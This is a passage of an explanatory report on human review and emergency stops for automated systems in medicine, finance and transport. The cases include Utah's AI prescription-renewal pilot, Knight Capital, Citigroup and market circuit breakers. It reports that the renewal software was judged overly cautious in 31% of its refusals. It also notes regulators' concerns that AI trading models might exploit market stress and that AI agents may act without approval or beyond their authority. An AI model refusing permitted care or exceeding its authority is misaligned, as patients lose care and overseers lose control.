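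The trial initially covered about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injectables. A patient proves her identity, names the drug and answers questions about side effects and changes in her health. The system can then renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

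Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the first two stages of review in Utah's pilot. Doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before anything reaches a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. In the third stage, they check only random samples. Other accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says doctors will sample 10% of cases in the second stage.

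Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, calls Utah the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. That is the trial's goal, but in October 2026 the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the system advised against renewal, doctors called it overly cautious in 31% of cases. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend renewing 720, and doctors would want more information on about 65 of those. It would advise against renewing the other 280, including about 87 that doctors thought it could have renewed.

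Doctronic also reports that at least one of two doctors agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals. The second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, though the state has started an independent review.

The early checks may also be too few to find rare dangers. Suppose the system makes one serious mistake per 1,000 patients. Even if doctors recognise every mistake, there is a 78% chance that they see none in the first 250 patients and a 29% chance that they see none in the first 1,250. The staged approach can show that serious mistakes are not common. To guard against rare ones, Utah has to rely on excluding certain drugs and on people who notice problems later, including pharmacists, who can send any renewal to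 a Doctronic doctor.

The trial has not yet shown what removing the doctor would save. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, since most measurements of benefit would come in later stages. As long as a doctor approves every renewal, patients gain little from the software's speed, and the state can't learn much about how the software would perform alone.

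In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for an immediate suspension of the whole trial and complained that it had learned of the project only after it was live. The state kept the trial but, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), dropped two drugs from the list. This partial withdrawal caused little disruption because patients could still ask a doctor to renew those two drugs.

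A second Utah trial relaxes its checks sooner because it covers less dangerous products. Since October 2026, software from Nolla Health has been able to choose among eight acne creams and gels for adults. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews the prescriptions of the first 100 patients in advance and those of the next 400 in weekly batches, then at least 10% each month. The app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a visit to a dermatologist, so reviewing every prescription could easily cost more than the service. Each prescription will carry a clinician's name even if no person wrote it. Unless that clinician has a real chance to catch mistakes, he or she risks the unfair blame that Elish describes.

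### FDA's test of independent review

Utah had to waive its law because software was taking over a clinician's decision. Other software only advises clinicians, and a US statute exempts some of it from regulation as a medical device. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies the exemption.

The software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. She must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

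To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, what data it needs and how it performed in clinical studies. The doctor should also see relevant facts about her patient, including which values are missing or unexpected. If a program recommends an antibiotic, for instance, she needs enough information to judge whether it makes sense for this patient.

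A clinician also needs time to review the software's reasons before she acts. The FDA considers her unlikely to have that time when a decision is critical and urgent, so it regulates software for such decisions as a device. The agency adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. In one of its examples, software that predicts a patient's risk of heart problems can be exempt from device regulation if it predicts future risk in general, but it remains a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings, so developers may still be unsure which rules apply to them.

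The exemption in effect lets a clinician's review replace the FDA's when she can check the software's advice. Software whose advice she can't check has to meet the rules for devices, which may then allow it to work without her. The retinal software took this route because it analyses images, which made it ineligible for the exemption.

This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate checks, but it is based on what the software is meant to make possible. A company could provide a clear explanation that hardly any doctor reads. The trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that training and an opportunity to disagree do not guarantee independent judgement. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to test usability. Planting wrong recommendations to see whether doctors catch them would be a stronger test.

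### Patients who decline AI and insurers that deny care

A patient may be unable to refuse software that her doctor can overrule, partly because she may not know it is being used. In B-PRODUCTIVE, all 993 eligible patients gave written consent to the AI examination. Utah requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, and a patient who objects can ask a doctor to renew the prescription instead. That is hardest for the people the trial is mainly meant to help, who live where doctors are scarce or can't afford a visit.

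Swedish breast screening is different because the software is used after the patient has left. Lund University says that women notice no difference. A woman could avoid AI by skipping screening, but she would lose the radiologists' reading too. A screening service that offered an opt-out would have to arrange about one extra reading for each woman who used it. She would then get the double reading that used to be standard, which detected fewer cancers in the trial. Some women might still prefer it, and the service could provide it with little extra work as long as it kept enough radiologists.

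In health insurance, patients may have more to fear from a system that denies them care than from one that provides it. Insurers use software in "utilization review" to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and so whether to pay for it. California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, limits this use. Under the law, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

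The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024) quotes the argument of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs". Insurers' financial incentive is another reason for the rule. A wrong denial harms the patient but saves the insurer the price of the treatment unless she or her doctor contests it. An insurer that considered only its own costs and benefits might therefore review too few denials.

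The rule need not slow down every decision, because its explicit ban covers decisions that deny, delay or change care. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its software finds 900 that clearly meet the criteria. If staff can approve those quickly, clinicians have to study only the other 100. At six minutes each, that takes ten hours instead of 100. However, the act separately says that only clinicians may make "a determination of medical necessity", which a cautious insurer might apply to approvals as well.

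The law also limits how long the human check can hold up treatment. Insurers normally have five business days to decide once they have the necessary information, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat to her health. A denial must come with clinical reasons and instructions for filing a grievance. The treating doctor must also receive the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. These requirements make it easier to challenge a denial that nobody considered properly.

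SB 1120 still has the weakness that Green found in many policies on human oversight. It lists what the clinician must consider but sets no minimum review time, and it does not require insurers to measure how often clinicians disagree with the software. The clinician also works for the insurer or one of its contractors. The regulator can inspect the software, and the insurer must periodically review the software's performance, so an audit could uncover perfunctory review by clinicians. Planting cases in which the software wrongly recommends denial would test for this more directly. The act does not let patients keep software out of the process, but a clinician must consider each patient's case whether or not the patient knows about the software or objects to it.

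### Stopping automated insulin delivery

A clinician can review a mammogram or a denied request before the result takes effect, but automated insulin delivery adjusts doses too often for a clinician to review each change first. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor measures the patient's glucose every few minutes, and software uses the readings to adjust how much insulin a pump delivers. Many of these systems use conventional control algorithms rather than machine learning, but stopping them raises the same problem.

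Software that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, many of them while the patient sleeps, so nobody could approve each one. Instead, the patient sets limits, usually tells the system about meals, and responds to alarms. The product therefore has to be safe enough to act alone for most of the day. The FDA counts continuous glucose readings as a "pattern", so software that analyses them doesn't qualify for the exemption for decision support.

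A patient can switch off the automation in her insulin pump, but this does not leave her in a safe state. The pump typically returns to a preset rate, and she has to work out any extra doses herself. That rate may be too low during an illness or too high after exercise, and too much insulin can make her lose consciousness. If the pump stops completely, she is in danger within hours because its fast-acting insulin soon wears off. Without replacement insulin, she can develop ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can be fatal.

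A person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin all the time, so her pump can't be left off indefinitely the way a car can be left parked. The best way to stop depends on what has gone wrong. Pausing the pump is right when her glucose is falling, but only for a while, and it makes matters worse when her glucose is already too high.

To stop her automated insulin system safely, a patient needs a way to measure her glucose, a supply of insulin with pens or syringes, and the knowledge to choose her doses. The equipment costs little compared with emergency treatment, but the knowledge may fade. Someone who has used an automated system since childhood may never have managed a whole night without it, and her old preset insulin rate may no longer suit her. She could practise with her doctor's guidance, though this would be less convenient and her glucose might be less well controlled on those days.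 It would also help to have a relative or school nurse who knows what to do if she is too ill to act.

### Medicine on the six features

The cases differ most in how much time a person has and in what happens when the system stops.

| Case | Time for a person to decide | After the system stops | Position the case mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Days | Two radiologists read every image again | Less review, with a radiologist still involved |
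| Retinal screening | Minutes, if the visit is to end with a result | Patients join the specialist's queue | Requiring a specialist slows useful care |
| Prescription renewal | Days, if the patient asks before her supply runs out | A doctor renews the prescription | Early checks are justified, but the saving is unproven |
| Denial of care | Up to five business days, or 72 hours if urgent | Clinicians assess the requests unaided | People should keep the power to overrule a denial |
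| Insulin delivery | Minutes | The patient has to manage her own doses | People need a fallback they can use |

The number of cases per reviewer matters most in retinal screening, where three specialists could not clear their queue. Insurers can limit their clinicians' workload by sending them only the proposed denials. With insulin, no affordable number of reviewers would be enough.

Whether an error is reversible often depends on when somebody finds it. A doctor can correct a mistaken renewal of a skin cream with little harm, but lost sight or the harm from a late cancer diagnosis may be permanent. That risk is a reason for more checking in cancer and eye screening, yet the randomised trials found that software could reduce the work of checking while at least as many patients got useful care. The risk of irreversible harm therefore doesn't justify requiring a specialist's review when waiting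 for it also lets disease progress.

Software that many hospitals share could miss the same kind of tumour in all of them. MASAI tested whether AI-supported screening worked during the trial, so it gives little reassurance about a faulty update released later. A health service would need to keep comparing results across clinics and be able to return to the previous version or to human readers.

The ability to go back to working without AI depends on whether people can still do the work. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to worry that doctors who become used to AI may lose skill, and a radiologist who reads fewer low-risk mammograms also gets less practice. This supports the defenders of refusal, who want a working fallback. The critics who doubt human override have the better argument about review that nobody tests, including review by the doctors whose independence is a premise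 of the FDA's exemption.

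## Trading halts, credit decisions and payments in finance

Trading software, like an insulin pump, acts too often for anyone to approve each step, so a firm has to set limits beforehand and keep an emergency stop in case those limits fail. A decision about a loan or a suspicious payment, however, concerns one customer and can usually wait for a person to review it. A large bank may need both kinds of stop, and they differ greatly in cost.

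### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program was conventional software rather than AI. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets.

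The program, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to open on 1 August. The code reused a yes/no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work. When the scheme opened, the seven updated servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending child orders. From 212 parent orders, Knight made over 4 million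 trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

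Senior staff also noticed large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit could have taken effect almost at once. The monitoring screen depended on a person to notice a problem, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

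The engineers then looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for such incidents, and the SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The fault cost Knight about $10 million a minute on average, so a ten-minute delay in disconnecting would cost about $100 million. If disconnecting for ten minutes without good reason would have cost, say, $1 million in lost business and compensation, Knight should have disconnected as soon as it thought the chance of a serious fault was above about 1%. An engineer who wants to understand a problem before acting will wait for far stronger evidence, which is a reason to settle the rule for stopping before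 anything goes wrong.

One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but the firm had not applied the idea to SMARS.

### Limits before the trade and a switch after it

Rule 15c3-5, which should have prevented the loss, was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted it for brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or give customers that access. These brokers must have controls to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have a suspect price or size, or appear to be duplicates. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

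Knight had assessed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. But the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

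The controls in Rule 15c3-5 run automatically, so they add little delay to an ordinary trade. Their main ongoing burdens are maintenance and false stops, in which a limit blocks a large but genuine order.

*Kill functionality*, Article 12 of a 2017 EU regulation on algorithmic trading, also requires an emergency stop. An investment firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market where it trades, and to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Knowing the source of each order makes false stops cheaper, because the firm can halt one suspect algorithm and leave the others running.

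The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that one decision can withdraw all its orders at once. Where there is a central button, ESMA recommends gradual procedures, because suddenly cancelling everything could itself disrupt the market.

The exchange provides a second way to cancel orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in certain circumstances, for example if the member asks because its own system cannot delete them, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

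Neither switch can undo a completed trade. If Knight had cancelled its orders after five minutes, it would still have owned hundreds of millions of dollars of unwanted shares, whose value could fall while it tried to sell them. Halting a trading program therefore does not make the firm's position fully safe, and the earlier limits matter more than the switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which contains Article 12, also calls for checks before an order goes out, real-time alerts during trading, and further controls afterwards.

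### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup in London, the software warned a person in time to stop a mistaken order. On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a window appeared at 8:56 with 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader did not notice the mistake and overrode every warning that could be overridden. A second window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

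The warnings came from "soft blocks", which let the trader continue after a warning, and "hard blocks", which do not. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, 65 of the 711 messages were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The window displayed them together, and traders could easily "click through", much as the Therac-25's operators could press "P".

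| Stage | What happened to the order |
|---|---|
| Trader's entry | $444 billion instead of $58 million |
| Hard blocks in the order system | Stopped $248 billion |
| Second warning window | Trader confirmed the remaining $196 billion |
| First checks in the trading algorithm | Blocked seven more orders, leaving $189 billion |
| Later checks in the algorithm | Suspended orders worth $163 billion during trading |
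| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The order was so large that selling even 0.7% of what reached the algorithm made a broad index of European shares outside the UK fall just over 4% within five minutes and cost Citigroup $48 million. The bank would probably have lost much more if the algorithm had not been designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day.

The staff responsible for catching such errors did not help. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts. Another team's system had filtered out most of the relevant alerts. That team reported the problem by e-mail at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had discovered the mistake and cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

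Human intervention worked after 14 minutes, but the approval step had already failed twice. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that a hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

Such a block would have cost little. If it wrongly stopped one genuine order a week and a senior colleague took 15 minutes to release it, that would add 13 hours of work a year, plus whatever the delays cost clients. By comparison, the two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million.

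Limits also go out of date. The FCA found that Citigroup raised one important threshold when markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, then failed to review whether it was still effective. A firm that loosens a limit to avoid false stops needs a process for tightening it again.

### Stopping the whole market

Exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once with market-wide circuit breakers, which they introduced after American shares lost over a fifth of their value in one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m.

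The exchanges set these levels by trial and error. They first used a fixed number of points on the Dow Jones index, which became a smaller percentage fall as the index rose. In October 1997 this caused a false stop, when a fall of only 4.5% triggered a halt. Prices fell again after trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the lowest threshold to 10%, which was too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes.

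In March 2020, as Covid spread, the 7% halt took effect four times in ten days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) analysed what happened.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the day's close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | Down 5.2% |

The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds each time. The futures exchange in Chicago was not connected to the automatic signal, so its staff manually stopped trading there after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders bought and sold some 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days. All the shares in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

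A 15-minute halt takes up about 4% of the trading day. It harms people who have a good reason to trade at that moment, such as a fund that needs cash to repay its investors or a firm that wants to reduce its risk. While they wait, the news that made them want to trade may get worse. But a halt also gives people time to check information and buyers time to arrive.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, advised by large trading and investment firms, so they were assessing their own system. They were also inconsistent about how much volatility fell. They wrote in one passage that it settled at about the level of the rest of that turbulent spring, but in their conclusions that it returned to about the level of January, before the crisis.

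*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares stocks to try to isolate the effect of the halts. It finds that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. A halt may therefore make trading more expensive briefly and still help bring buyers back.

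### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A trading halt could also cause the sell-off it is meant to contain. If traders expect a halt, some may sell early while they still can, and their sales push prices closer to the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to explain how the prospect of a trading halt can make one more likely. During a halt, investors cannot sell their shares, whatever the news. As a halt becomes more likely, they want to hold fewer shares, and the price has to drop further to attract buyers. Prices therefore become more volatile near the threshold that triggers a halt, which makes the halt more likely still.

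*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) describes how the researchers tested this on trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached the threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but a market that has fallen almost 7% is likely to be volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the volatility the rule caused.

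In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

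*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found evidence against the magnet effect in 3,271 short trading interruptions on two major European markets. Trading slowed and traders became less aggressive as prices approached the threshold. Both findings could be right, because a trader caught in a short interruption had less to lose than an investor in Shanghai who faced a whole day without trading.

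The evidence from March 2020 is mixed on whether price falls accelerate as they near the threshold for a halt. Research by the WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back just before the halts, while the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that price falls appeared to accelerate toward the threshold. The MWCB Working Group points out that on 11 March the index fell 6.07% and never reached the 7% threshold. On each of the four days with a halt, the index later fell further than 7%, so prices did not settle at the threshold.

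But March 2020 is a poor test of the theory, because the market approached the threshold gradually only once, over about two hours on 18 March. The other three halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, and one of them came just one second after the opening.

Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, saw no obvious signs in March 2020 that the market had stopped working properly, and told Vereckey that it would probably have been fine without the halts. He suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone. That should reduce false stops, but someone would have to judge the evidence during a crash, whereas traders can plan around a fixed threshold.

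Other research suggests that the design of a halt matters more than whether there is one. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) shows in a model that well-calibrated halts can prevent people from selling merely because they fear that others will. A pause gives traders useful time to think only if they can learn something new during it. *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2020) found that halts in a laboratory market could have perverse effects when traders had poor information.

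### When a credit score counts as the decision

A lender can usually spend a day on a loan application without doing much harm, and the applicant may want a person to consider it. Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan.

There are exceptions when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, when the law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to get human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. A lender can therefore automate its decisions as long as it maintains a way for people to reach someone who can change them.

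Lenders had a possible way around the article. When a credit agency calculates a score for a bank and the bank refuses the loan, the agency can say that it decided nothing, and the bank can say that one of its employees made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who could not get a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

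The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might be unable to find out how the score worked, because the lender that refused her would not know and the agency that knew would have no duty to tell her. Perfunctory human approval is therefore a weaker legal defence, since the score still counts as an automated decision if an employee nearly always follows it. The court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score before it no longer draws strongly on it.

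In a second case, about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled in February 2025 that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. Someone who learns from the explanation that the agency has confused her with a person of the same name can then contest that specific error.

In Britain, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more decisions without human involvement, provided that people can still ask for a human to intervene and can challenge the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. When they take effect, the human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also cover credit scoring of individuals.

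### What lenders' discretion adds

A right to human intervention is worth more if the person is likely to reach a better decision. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested this in *Machine + Man*, a field experiment with lenders who used an AI credit model. A randomly chosen group could adjust the model's assessment with a slider. They made better credit decisions on average than lenders without the slider, which suggests that they had useful information about borrowers that the model lacked.

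A result in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) seems to conflict with this. In a randomised experiment in car lending, loans underwritten by an algorithm earned about 10% more profit than loans underwritten by people. The gap was larger for complicated loans, where one might expect human judgement to help most.

The first experiment tested whether people given a model's advice could improve on it, and the second tested whether a model could replace people. A lender could reasonably conclude from both that the model should make the initial assessment and staff should be able to adjust it when they have additional information.

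Staff may also use their discretion for the wrong reasons. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied a German bank where loan officers entered applicants' details into a scoring system and could not override the score. When the first score was just too low, officers whose pay depended on how much they lent often changed the details and tried again. Discretion is more likely to help if lenders reward staff for how well loans perform, though that may take years to become clear.

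The value of a review also depends on what the loan is worth. Suppose a lender earns $500 if a borrower repays and loses $4,000 if the borrower defaults. It should lend only if the chance of default is below about 11%. The model estimates one applicant's chance of default at 15% and rejects her. A reviewer phones her and learns that she has a secure new job, which lowers the chance to 8% and makes the loan worth $140 on average. If each review costs $20 and finds such information for one rejected applicant in five, the lender gains an average of $8 per review.

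At one applicant in ten, the lender would lose $6 on the review and have no commercial reason to offer it. That calculation leaves out the applicant's own benefit from the loan, which is an argument for giving her a legal right to a review. The lender is also likely to underestimate the benefits of review, because it sees which loans go bad but rarely learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

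### Holding a suspicious payment

A customer may need protection from a payment she has ordered herself. In a typical scam, a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank and persuades her to move her savings to a "safe" account. The software receives a valid instruction from the real customer. The thief can pass the money on within minutes of receiving it, so the bank has a much better chance of protecting her before the transfer than afterwards.

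British banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, an amendment to the payment services rules has allowed them to hold it for up to 72 hours longer. A bank can do this only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty and needs the extra time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless doing so would be unlawful, and compensate the customer for any resulting interest or charges.

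The rule suits automated fraud detection because software can flag a few payments among millions and let the rest through. But scams are rare, so most of the flagged payments may be legitimate. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are scams worth £2,000 each. Its software flags 60 of the scams and one in 1,000 legitimate payments.

| Per million payments | |
|---|---|
| Scams held | 60 |
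| Honest payments held | About 1,000 |
| Staff time, at 15 minutes each | 265 hours |
| Staff cost, at £30 an hour | £7,950 |
| Loss prevented if every victim believes the warning | £120,000 |
| Loss prevented if half do | £60,000 |

The bank holds about 17 honest payments for each scam it finds. If half the victims believe the warning, the delays are worth it as long as they cost honest customers less than about £52 each on average. A delay may cost almost nothing when a customer is moving money to a savings account, but it could cost a house buyer thousands of pounds if the purchase depends on the money arriving that afternoon. A bank could reduce this cost by first calling the customers who have the most to lose from waiting.

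The published fraud totals do not measure the rule's effect. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses to these scams rose 12% from a year earlier in the first half of 2025, while the number of cases fell 8%. In the same month that banks gained the power to delay payments, they also generally became required to reimburse victims, up to £85,000, which gave them another new reason to prevent the scams. To separate the effects, a bank would have to compare similar payments that it did and did not hold. It would also have to record how many of the held payments were legitimate and how much the delay harmed those customers.

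### Leaving a supplier

Banks buy much of their software, and an emergency stop is of limited use if a bank can't work without the supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to prepare to stop using outside technology services that support critical or important functions.

A firm must document, test and review an exit plan. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data and the service to another supplier or in-house without disrupting its business. The contract must also require the old supplier to keep working during a transition period. These requirements cover cases where the supplier becomes insolvent or its service deteriorates badly.

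The duty to have an exit plan for suppliers is less suited to a sudden fault. A bank could have a good plan for replacing its credit model over nine months and still have nobody who can assess a loan tomorrow. Changing suppliers may not remove the fault either, if the new supplier uses the same cloud service or underlying AI model. The bank would have to test its plan by operating without the system for a while, as a hospital or a benefits office would. The duty also does not cover a model the bank built itself.

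In their 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the FCA found that 75% of UK financial firms already used AI. 55% of the uses that firms described involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These are shares of uses, not decisions, and one fraud filter may make more decisions in a day than all of a bank's loan officers in a year. A third of the uses relied on outside suppliers.

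In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England warned that autonomous trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. Rule 15c3-5 might not prevent this, because each order could be within the firm's limits. The Bank also feared that many firms using similar models would buy and sell at the same time.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, listed several risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, including that they may act without a person's approval or exceed the authority their user intended. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, but did not prescribe this for every action. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised UK authorities for waiting to see what would happen, and asked for stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock. Such a test could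 show whether firms' stops still work when many firms need to use them at once.

### Trading, credit and payments on the six features

| | Trading | Credit | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Fractions of a second | Hours or days | Up to a few days if the bank holds the payment |
| Actions per reviewer | Far too many to read | Manageable for borderline and disputed cases | Manageable if the software flags few payments |
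| State after a stop | No new trades, but the firm may hold risky positions | Applicant waits for the money | Money stays in the account and the recipient waits |
| Reversing an error | The firm must trade again at the new price | A later offer may come too late | Difficult once the thief has moved the money |
| Many copies failing together | Firms sell at the same time | Lenders refuse the same people | Banks miss the same new scam |
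| Working without the system | Only slowly and at low volume | Possible with trained loan officers | Staff can check only a small share of payments |

In trading, critics of human override are right about prior approval. Nobody could have read Knight's 1,500 orders a second, and the Citigroup trader approved a $196 billion mistake. But the same cases support defenders of override on the emergency stop, because both firms lost money for as long as nobody used it. An automatic limit would have helped Knight more than a better-trained supervisor would.

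People have time to help with credit and payment decisions, so the evidence on staff discretion matters more there. It favours giving staff the cases where they can learn something new, for example by phoning an applicant about her job or finding out from a customer who told her to move her savings.

If every bank in a country relies on the same agency's credit score, an applicant whose record is wrong can refuse one lender's automated decision and get the same answer from the next. A single lender can't solve this, because even a competent reviewer at each bank may see the same wrong score. The SCHUFA judgment lets the applicant challenge the score at the agency that produced it, and a correction there reaches all the lenders at once.

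## Remote help, takeover and safe stopping in transport

A vehicle that stops may block others, whereas a payment that a bank holds leaves the money where it was. A train can usually brake and wait, because the signals hold back the train behind it. A car has to stop where nobody will run into it and where it does not block an ambulance. An airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, which can take hours over an ocean.

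When a self-driving car cannot continue, it makes a stop that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that this term overstates how safe the stop is, since it means only a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. Companies can back up that stop with a driver who takes over on request, an attendant on board, or remote staff who send guidance to the car.

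### Drivers who take over on request

Some cars let the driver look away from the road as long as she takes back control when the system signals her to. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long this takes. The mean was 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres in that time. Averages in different experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and slower when holding a device such as a phone.

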